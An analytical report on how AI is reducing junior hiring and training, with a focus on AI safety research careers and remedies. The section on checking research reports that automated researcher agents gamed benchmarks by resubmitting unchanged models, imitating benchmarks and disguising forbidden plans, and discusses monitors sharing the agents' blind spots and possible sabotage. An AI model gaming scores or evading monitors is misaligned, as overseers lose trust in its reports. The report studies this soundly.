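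Education makes the biggest difference in the table. Holding the share of graduates constant cuts the gap by half or more, and holding all three factors constant leaves neither gap statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs, so anything that hurt graduates, possibly including lost learning during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, so holding education constant may also remove part of AI's real effect. Weaker graduates also can't explain why, in jobs where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed.

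The result may also be specific to firms that use ADP, which tend to be large. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young people was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, an official household survey, and the true figure for the latter could plausibly be zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster than the rest in the survey. So there is good evidence of a fall in private office work, but poor evidence of one across the whole economy. Some young people may also have moved to small employers that the payroll sample misses.

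### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms instead of occupations avoids some of these problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. According to Ide's summary, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Until the end of 2022, the balance between juniors and seniors at adopters had hardly changed relative to other firms. In a May 2026 version, which extends the sample to 65 million workers, Hosseini and Lichtinger describe two ways AI can reduce demand for juniors. It can do their tasks, or make the whole firm productive enough to need fewer people.

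A rise in interest rates that hit all firms equally can't explain the difference between firms that adopted AI and those that didn't. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been cutting junior posts for other reasons, or may have had more staff working from home. Job adverts are also a rough measure of adoption. A firm whose employees all use chatbots counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for an AI specialist, which would hide part of any effect. If juniors turned away by adopters find work at the other firms, the comparison exaggerates the total loss of junior jobs.

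Research on start-ups covers firms that never had a traditional junior intake to cut. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, reports on a working paper by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning of INSEAD and Harvard Business School. They studied start-ups from 2020 to 2024, including those that had been through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies, and other American start-ups backed by venture capital. They call a start-up AI-native if its staff rely on AI and its product lets customers automate work that used to need people.

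AI-native start-ups are 25% smaller than their peers. Their shares of entry-level workers and managers are each about 15% lower, while their share of senior workers is 20% higher. If the 15% is a relative difference, an AI-native start-up has about 36% fewer entry-level staff than its peers (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64). Investors value these companies about as highly as the others, so being small doesn't seem to hold them back.

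These companies also hire more people from elite universities and from Silicon Valley. Founders with those connections might have hired experienced friends whatever they were building, so the comparison can't separate their preferences from the effect of AI. Still, it suggests that new companies can do without juniors for at least a few years if other firms have already trained enough seniors.

Other studies have found mixed results. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people for AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. According to Ide's review, chatbots spread widely in Denmark but had little measurable effect on earnings. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced younger workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production.

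AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring in American offices. Comparisons of occupations and comparisons of firms both support this, and they have different weaknesses. How much AI explains is much less certain. In the payroll data alone, it could account for anything from most of the gap to almost none of it, depending on how the analysis treats education.

### What programmers learned with AI help

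The clearest experiment on learning comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave two short coding tasks to 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The tasks required Trio. Half the programmers had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

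The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while none of the AI users did.

The largest gap was in debugging, finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill they would need to check code written by an AI.

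Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
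| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts learned roughly as much as people without AI. They ran into many errors and fixed them without help. Those who kept sending errors to the assistant scored lowest on the quiz and took the longest.

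The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Someone who already understands this kind of programming may prefer to ask about concepts and would also do better on the quiz. So the table doesn't prove that telling juniors to ask for explanations would make them learn more. An employer could test this by randomly giving some juniors an assistant that explains concepts but doesn't write code.

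Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that readers treat the paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The paper doesn't show that AI users were slower. It also doesn't show any damage to skills they already had, since it tested only what they had learned about Trio that day.

The participants were more experienced than typical juniors. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. The AI group still scored lower at every level of experience. Over months at work, a junior could shrink the gap by returning to things they didn't understand the first time, or widen it by forming a habit of never trying. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that write code on their own to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

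### Explanations or answers

Other experiments have found mixed effects of AI on learning, but their results are surprisingly consistent about when it helps and when it harms. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Fan and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people writing essays. Those people wrote better essays, but they learned no more than the others and checked their own work less. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found that AI help improved people's work but made them perform worse when they had to continue without it. Most of the harm was among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

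In an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that those who had been able to use an AI assistant did better on supervised tests taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to write text lost their advantage as soon as they could no longer use it.

These effect sizes are easier to compare as ranks. Among 100 people who learn without AI, an average learner ranks about 50th from the bottom.

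| Experiment | Effect in standard deviations | Where an average learner with AI would rank |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | +0.27 | About 61st from the bottom |
| Trials with 1,222 participants | −0.42 | About 34th |
| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 | About 23rd |

In all three, people who used AI to understand something did better than those who used it to get something done. The earlier warning applies here too, because participants chose how to use it. But employers usually want tasks done quickly, so most jobs seem closer to the experiments in which people learned less.

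When a junior does better work with AI, that is weak evidence that they are learning. Shen and Tamkin cite research on call centres in which an AI assistant helped staff resolve 15% more problems on average, and the least experienced workers tend to gain most from such tools. They also cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. An employer who looked only at finished work could promote people who can't yet do that work without AI.

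### Automation and apprenticeship

Surgery had a version of this problem before language models. Beane's study of surgical trainees found that robots had reduced the amount of practice they got. Such trainees still have jobs and experts to learn from, but too few chances to operate.

In Ide's model, novices do routine work in exchange for training. When machines take over some of that work, the best experts hire fewer novices, and the harm comes from this rather than from lost practice.

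People in the model live for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks, of which machines can do I. Machines have productivity m and novices h, which is lower. An expert with skill q who uses machines wherever possible produces

q × m^I × h^(N − I)

and hires N − I novices. Ide assumes that N − I is greater than one. Each leading expert then has more than one successor, while the weakest experts attract no novices and their methods die out. That is how the economy grows.

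Now suppose that machines learn to do another Δ tasks. After t periods, output compared with what it would otherwise have been is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1 − θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

Here θ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. The first term is the gain from machines doing the tasks better. The second is also a gain, because novices the best experts no longer need move to weaker experts, who can then produce something too. The third is a loss that starts at zero and grows with each generation, because those novices learned from weaker experts and pass on what they learned.

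In one of Ide's examples, machines are twice as productive as novices, N is 2.7, I is 1, and θ and Δ are both 0.5. A period seems to be about ten years. Every novice still has a job after the change.

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast, but they show why the problem could go unnoticed for decades. Ide proves that the change lowers total welfare if people give enough weight to the future.

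The conclusion reverses if automation frees enough of the experts' time. Suppose an expert runs three projects with four juniors on each, 12 in all, and AI replaces one junior per project. If each project also takes 10% less supervision, the expert can run 3.3 projects and teach 10 juniors. If each takes 40% less, the expert can run five projects and teach 15. In general, the best experts teach more people if the share of supervision time saved is larger than the share of juniors replaced. The same happens if AI creates enough new work that only people can do.

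Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, and cites the Stanford study and Hosseini and Lichtinger. Those studies measure the number of junior jobs, so they can't show who is teaching the people in them. Ide's only evidence about who teaches them is anecdotes of graduates going to smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

The model's simplest version also treats every routine task as equally good training, but a junior analyst probably learns more from checking a financial model than from formatting the slides. AI's early effects could therefore be better than the model implies if it mostly takes over the formatting, and worse if it takes over the checking, because the junior would then work beside the expert but see little of how the expert thinks. In an extension, Ide considers tasks that teach nothing and people who learn through their own innovation.

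### Could AI tutors shorten training?

The machines in Ide's model do tasks but don't teach. A real AI assistant can explain an error at any hour without taking an expert's time. Contractor and Reyes's result suggests that people can retain what it teaches them for at least a week. If juniors learned the basics from AI, experts could spend their time on the parts that need an expert. Beck's argument that AI makes juniors a better investment depends partly on juniors learning from AI in this way.

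So far, the experiments have mostly tested knowledge that can be written down, such as the concepts behind a software library. It's much less clear whether AI can teach tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds, roughly, in labour market data. Employment grew more slowly for young people in jobs that depend more on formal knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in jobs that depend more on experience. The first pattern is no longer statistically significant after accounting for education, but the second remains significant, which suggests that employers are paying for skills that AI tutors haven't yet been shown to teach.

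Faster training also can't make up for a large cut in hiring. Suppose an employer cuts its intake by 19%, from 100 juniors a year to 81, and 10% of each cohort leaves annually, as in the cohort model. With three years of training, the number who reach mid-career falls from 73 to 59. If AI tutoring cuts training to two years, 66 of the 81 reach mid-career. To get back to 73, the employer would have to train them in one year.

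AI tutoring could increase entry-level hiring if employers used the supervision time it saves to take on more juniors. If juniors needed supervision for two years instead of three, and took as much of a supervisor's time each year as they do now, the same supervisors could train 50% more juniors.

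## How AI is changing junior research jobs in AI safety

AI safety employers may use AI to train more junior researchers or to manage without them, depending on how much of a junior's job AI can do. That job includes reading earlier papers, writing code, running experiments, checking and analysing the results, writing them up and learning to choose the next question.

### How agents handle a whole project

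Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two projects that included all these tasks. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question, from the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how an AI model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from data it has already processed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. One of the researchers behind each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

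Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up when the results were weak, and presented the failures as findings. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

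| Task | What the agents did well | What they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Wrote long literature reviews | Cited 16 and 36 papers, where the original authors cited 52 and 69 |
| Coding | Wrote all the code and repaired crashing servers | Left a sprawling set of folders |
| Running experiments | Ran hundreds without help | Made many of them too small to settle anything |
| Checking | Found a statistical error behind a surprising result | Gave serious and trivial criticisms similar weight |
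| Analysis | Dropped claims that later tests contradicted | Drew sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests |
| Writing | Produced complete papers | Wrote densely and exceeded the page limit |
| Choosing the next question | Began with sensible hypotheses | Abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours and never changed course |

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their coauthors for predictions beforehand. Nearly all who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic.

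The agents had to work without a supervisor, which juniors don't normally do. A new fellow might also write a poor paper after six days alone. An experienced researcher who checked in once a day would probably have noticed the agents' tiny datasets. The experiment is therefore better evidence about replacing independent researchers than about replacing juniors. Juniors' clearest contribution is currently running experiments, which is also where the agents needed the least help.

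### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when somebody has already decided how to measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong.

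For each fault, four agents survey the literature. Five automated researchers then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposes a method, describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submits the code to another AI system, which checks it against the rules. If the code passes, the researcher trains a small model for about 30 minutes and receives a score. It can read the other researchers' results before it tries again.

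The score combines three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests for the fault. On each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents try to increase the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 40% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the geometric mean is zero, although the ordinary average is 27%. An agent therefore can't do well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

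The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

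For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The 30 ideas they received covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents made about 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A second attempt might have fixed some of those problems. The researchers also averaged only 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, so many were probably still junior or newly mid-career.

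For jobs, cost matters more than whether people or agents got better results. One idea from a person, at eight hours of work, cost up to $1,200. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, or $960 for the full 48, excluding the cost of computing and the other agents. Even if a person would eventually do better with time to keep revising an idea, few employers will want to pay a junior to try variations that agents can try this cheaply.

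Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. The 30 runs that began this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents began by reading people's published work, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

People still chose the faults, built the benchmarks and wrote the rules against cheating. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should keep building the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the best ones. Deciding what a benchmark should measure takes more research taste than running one, so it is a difficult first job for a junior researcher.

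### Hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic has already changed whom it hires. On 16 October 2026, the Anthropic Institute, the company's unit for studying the effects of powerful AI, published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon, Massenkoff and McCrory. The report is based on personnel records, data on AI use, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees. Massenkoff and McCrory are economists at Anthropic, Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Catipon works for the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

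Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Their share of hires may fall further, because only 6% of the company's technical job adverts now target juniors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic dejó de contratar juniors* (2026).

Adverts for junior jobs dropped sharply from December 2025. In January, the teams that used Claude most began discussing whether they still needed as many juniors, since Claude could write code and find bugs. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a company survey that month, roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had reduced their hiring, according to NDTV.

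Most managers did not report hiring less because of AI. Some may have hired as many people as before but chosen more experienced ones, so the survey is consistent with the fall in junior hiring. Infobae also reports that juniors' share fell most in the jobs where staff use Claude for the most complex tasks, which makes it more likely that AI was partly responsible.

Other explanations are plausible. Anthropic could probably attract more experienced applicants as it became richer and better known, and it was growing so fast that it needed people who could run new teams. The company also has an interest in evidence that its AI agents do valuable work, because it sells them and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

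The study also looked at engineers' output with the agents. Code commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and found output rose sharply after adoption. They warn that people who choose to use agents may already have been more productive.

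They also found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. That is reassuring for software, but less so for research, where code can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

Since 2024, Anthropic's assessments of technical candidates have put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment and less on knowledge of a particular subject. One manager told the researchers that he expected AI models to remain uneven and therefore wanted people who could move between subjects. The share of technical assessments that mention how well candidates use AI tools tripled from about 5%.

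### What the percentages mean in people

The shares alone don't show whether Anthropic has fewer juniors. NDTV reports that the company tripled in size in a year, and Financial Express reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees over a similar period. The table is based on the assumptions that Anthropic started with 100 employees and that all these changes happened in the same year.

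| Group | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 | 2.8 times |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 | 1.8 times |
| More experienced technical staff | 48 | 144 | 3 times |

On these assumptions, the number of juniors rose by about 80%. The true increase since early 2025 is probably larger, because the 21% figure is more than a year old and the company was already growing then.

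It is less clear whether Anthropic now hires fewer juniors each month. Juniors' share of technical hires fell by two thirds, so their number is unchanged only if total technical hiring has tripled since early 2025. If it has doubled, Anthropic is hiring a third fewer juniors than it was then, and if it has quadrupled, a third more.

The company relies heavily on training done elsewhere, though it hasn't halted hiring as the FAA did in 2013. For every 100 employees it started with, it added 96 experienced technical people and 11 juniors. Some of the 96 were juniors it had promoted, but too few to account for most of the increase.

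A shortage of supervisors is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic went from about four experienced technical people per junior to about six. Many of these experienced people joined only recently, and some may already manage large teams, but Anthropic should still be able to supervise a junior more easily than a four-person non-profit could.

### What is known about safety teams

These figures cover all of Anthropic's technical departments, including those that build its products and run its computers, so its safety teams may have hired more or fewer juniors than the average.

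Agents are used most heavily in research. By August, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every hour their users worked. In the research organisations, which include much more than safety, the figure was 19 hours. A Russian news article, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that these figures count the time agents spend computing and using tools, not useful work.

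The hiring figures probably leave out Anthropic's fellows, who don't seem to count as employees. The company may be getting some of its junior research done through short placements instead of permanent jobs. Chen, for example, studied automated researchers as a fellow. But a four-month placement gives juniors only a small part of the supervised work they need.

METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the AI companies. It covers one month of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI, but METR could check the model's accuracy against only 34 known times.

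METR thinks the method probably overstates the time saved. The method covers only tasks for which people used AI, and the staff are specialists who would have done many of those tasks faster than a typical engineer. If AI makes half of a researcher's work three times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher finishes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. That could still reduce the need for junior help, but far less than a threefold speedup of the whole job would.

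### Do the tools favour seniors or juniors?

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought that AI tools favour experienced staff, who can catch an agent's mistakes. Juniors often build on bad code until somebody has to rewrite it all. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman later commented that AI companies still want Iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional research taste.

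The opposing view is that agents let juniors lead projects sooner. A junior who directs several agents has to choose questions, give clear instructions and judge the results, which is much of what a mid-career researcher does with human juniors. Chen and two colleagues studied 1,601 training methods, far more than three people could have coded and tested by hand. Engineers at Anthropic described becoming "leaders and managers of agents", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

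Juniors might also develop research taste faster. If taste comes from seeing which experiments work, someone who completes 30 experiments in a year should learn more than someone who completes six. But this depends on understanding why an experiment failed. A junior who only looks at the final scores could see hundreds of failures and learn little, much as the programmers who let AI fix their errors learned little about the library they used.

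Chen's project is only weak evidence for the optimistic view. Chen worked with an Anthropic researcher, so the project doesn't show what a fellow could do without experienced help. It also had clear scores, which make it easier for a junior to tell whether an agent has succeeded. But in this kind of research, the agents did just as well when they didn't start from a person's idea, so juniors could lead such projects early and still add little to what agents would have done alone. In open-ended research, where people can add more, agents made mistakes that a junior may not recognise.

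A fairer test would give junior and mid-career researchers the same agents and the same open-ended question, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing who wrote them. If the juniors did nearly as well, employers would have much less reason to insist on experience.

AI tools may also change how juniors learn from colleagues. In a staff survey in August 2025, Anthropic found that employees now take many questions to Claude first, and some reported fewer mentoring opportunities. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Supervisors who get fewer questions have more time, possibly enough to take on another junior. But they also learn from questions what a junior has misunderstood, so some mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

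### Who will check the research?

If agents do most of the coding and experiments, people will spend more time deciding whether to trust the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why this is difficult. It considers a plan in which AI agents and human researchers work out how to make the next generation of AI safe. The agents might sabotage the work, or nobody might find a solution. But even with honest agents, the research could look convincing and contain a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a system they should not, whereas if the research had plainly failed, they would know they had no solution.

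Bowkis and colleagues think such errors are likely because important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that benchmarks can measure, and they agree that their results may not apply where no such measure exists.

Even with benchmarks, some agents cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and a few did more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But the monitor and the agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may overlook the same things as the agents.

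At one hour each, checking all 1,601 attempts by hand would take one person nearly a year. Checking a random sample of 5% would take two weeks, but if 16 attempts had a hidden flaw, there would be a 44% chance that the sample contained none of them. If it did contain one, the person would still have to recognise the flaw.

Anthropic already produces more AI output than its staff can read. According to Financial Express, Wilmers and colleagues estimate that engineering and research employees would need 424 hours a week to read everything from interactive Claude sessions. If that figure is per person, as it appears to be, each week of work produces more than ten working weeks of reading. Reading all of it is unnecessary, but someone has to decide which parts matter.

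The people who found the faults in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had spent months on the same research questions. AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults, so AI could take over some of the checking. But both papers were bad, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft it saw, so it might have rejected a good paper too.

Infobae's columnist argues that people learn judgment by making mistakes on small tasks beside someone more experienced, and that AI took over those tasks first. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that some employees are moving further from the hands-on work that taught them their skills, and that "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with", as Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* reports.

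The cohort model gives a rough estimate of how much a general fall in junior hiring could reduce the number of people checking research. If every employer in the field hired two thirds fewer juniors from 2027, the mid-career level would be unaffected until 2030, when 24 people would reach it instead of 73. By 2034 the mid-career group would have shrunk from 299 to about 100. If the amount of research to check had tripled by then, each person in the group would have nine times as much to check.

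That scenario is pessimistic, because Anthropic itself seems to have more junior staff than before, and other employers may not follow its hiring policy. Experienced people from other fields could also do some of the checking. If AI systems become reliable reviewers before 2030, the field will need far fewer people to check work.

But someone would first have to establish that the AI reviewers were reliable. That is a reason to make sure some juniors still design experiments, find their own mistakes and defend their conclusions to someone who knows the subject well. Checking the reviewers might take only a few dozen people with excellent judgment, so it doesn't justify hiring juniors in large numbers.

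People may be able to learn to check research mainly by reviewing what agents produce. Employers could test this by planting errors in agents' papers and checking whether juniors who have mostly directed agents find as many as juniors who have done more of the research by hand.

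## Ways to build and rebuild the mid-career group

Juniors can learn to check research only if somebody employs them and has time to teach them. People in the field have suggested many ways to arrange this, mostly based on interviews and personal experience. The suggestions affect different career stages, and some would take up supervisors' time that others are meant to save.

| Measure | Who it affects | First results | Supervisors' time | Main support |
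|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations staff and research managers | Overloaded supervisors | Months | Saves time after a learning period | Employer surveys and interviews |
| New organisations | People looking for posts | A year or more | Uses time, unless founders bring supervisors | Examples and opinion |
| Longer placements | Fellows not yet independent | 6–12 months | High | Interviews |
| Four-week work trials | Applicants for jobs | Weeks | Low per person | Interviews |
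| Standard mentor evaluations | Fellows looking for work | The next hiring round | An hour or two per fellow | Interviews |
| Multi-year posts and grants | Juniors and mid-career staff | Gradual, over several years | Very low | Arithmetic |
| Structured learning with AI | Juniors | Months | Moderate | Experiments outside AI safety |
| Steady hiring after a halt | The future mid-career group | Three years | High but even | The cohort model |

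### Managers and operations staff

Clay, who traced fellowship alumni on LinkedIn, thinks the field's training is aimed too narrowly at researchers. In 2025 he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for people who wanted to do work other than research, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants. So someone who would be an outstanding manager but only a good researcher may be turned down and give up on the field. People who get in as researchers often end up running organisations or doing policy work, which may be their second-best skill. Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and described his confidence as medium.

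Employers seem to agree that managers are scarce. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey in which people who run AI safety organisations had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. The 80,000 Hours survey may be the one Barnes describes, so there are probably two surveys here rather than three.

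Operations staff can free up time for research supervision. Suppose a founder spends two days a week on hiring, budgets and office problems, and an operations lead takes over most of that work. If each junior needs one day of supervision a week, the founder could take on one or two more juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly argues that a good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. The need for operations staff may grow, because some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. 80,000 Hours knows of one non-profit that plans to expand from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

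Training for these jobs has started to appear. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley run by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation. Some residents worked as chiefs of staff at new or growing organisations. This is close to an apprenticeship, and it takes more time from experienced managers than from researchers. It is too early to know how many of the 27 will stay in such jobs.

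### Research managers

The case for research managers is more direct, since they take over part of the supervision. According to MATS's *Research Manager* job page, they give fellows structure and accountability and help mentors manage people. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. Candidates need to know something about the research and be good with people, and most who qualify would rather do research themselves.

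Sources disagree about how much a research manager needs to know about research. 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well. Kidd told Into AI Safety that technical skills are harder to pick up at work than operations skills, and that most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience. A reader of Clay's argument who had done a lot of hiring would choose a former researcher over a manager with an MBA, reasoning that the researcher could learn to manage people but the manager couldn't learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed, having once taught technical skills to non-technical staff who all dropped out.

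These are a few people's experiences, but they support splitting supervision into two jobs, as described earlier. Someone from outside research could do the management, but anyone who decides which experiments matter probably needs to have run some.

Research management could also be a step towards leading research. One researcher who managed six groups on a fellowship recommends a three-month contract as a manager to people who have published a first paper but haven't found a permanent job. A manager with five groups sees five mentors at work and helps 15 to 20 fellows, while a researcher would need more than a year to take part in that many projects. The manager makes no progress on their own research meanwhile, but gets some practice in supervision, which most junior posts don't offer.

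Much of the evidence for this shortage comes from MATS. 80,000 Hours based its article on a conversation with Kidd, the researcher who recommends contracts also cites him, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws heavily on MATS. Kidd may well be right, since MATS employs research managers and sees many organisations try to hire them. But Barnes's more independent survey emphasises chiefs of staff.

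### New organisations and their founders

New organisations could add posts if the field has too few. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than it gives people who build organisations, so potential founders become researchers or leave. He also thinks grantmakers have sometimes held back the growth of young organisations for fear of lowering the quality of the field.

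Kidd estimates that the number of people applying to mentor at MATS grows by 50% a year, but the number of researchers in the field by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger in eight years. He would like it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and he wants more support for incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab. Kidd founds and builds organisations himself, which he discloses as a conflict of interest, and he says he has less evidence than he would like.

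One commenter disagreed with Kidd, arguing that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb plenty of people, so growth doesn't depend on founders. They also thought that the best organisations came from people who had worked out their own view of the problem, usually by writing about it, and that encouraging inexperienced founders might instead produce companies that sell training environments to AI developers. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups to come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter expected many more, because the business had only recently become profitable.

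Kidd and the critic also disagreed about whether growth has already lowered quality. Kidd pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding scores and mentors' ratings had risen. The critic thought fellows had become better engineers but understood less about why AI might be dangerous. The falling acceptance rate can't settle this, since it would also fall if more unsuitable people applied. Higher ratings are better evidence, but if mentors mainly want engineering skill, their ratings will mostly reflect that.

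*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on whether there is a shortage of founders. Counting organisations wouldn't be enough, because a new one can create jobs without adding supervision. If a mid-career researcher who supervises two juniors leaves to start an organisation, those juniors need a new supervisor, and the founder will be busy raising money. Founding helps most when it frees someone whose employer had no room for a larger team, or brings in an experienced person from outside. A funder could ask each new organisation who will supervise its first juniors and how many hours a week that person has.

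### Longer placements or shorter trials

Some of the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted longer training placements because three months often doesn't show whether a fellow can work independently. Others wanted four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates.

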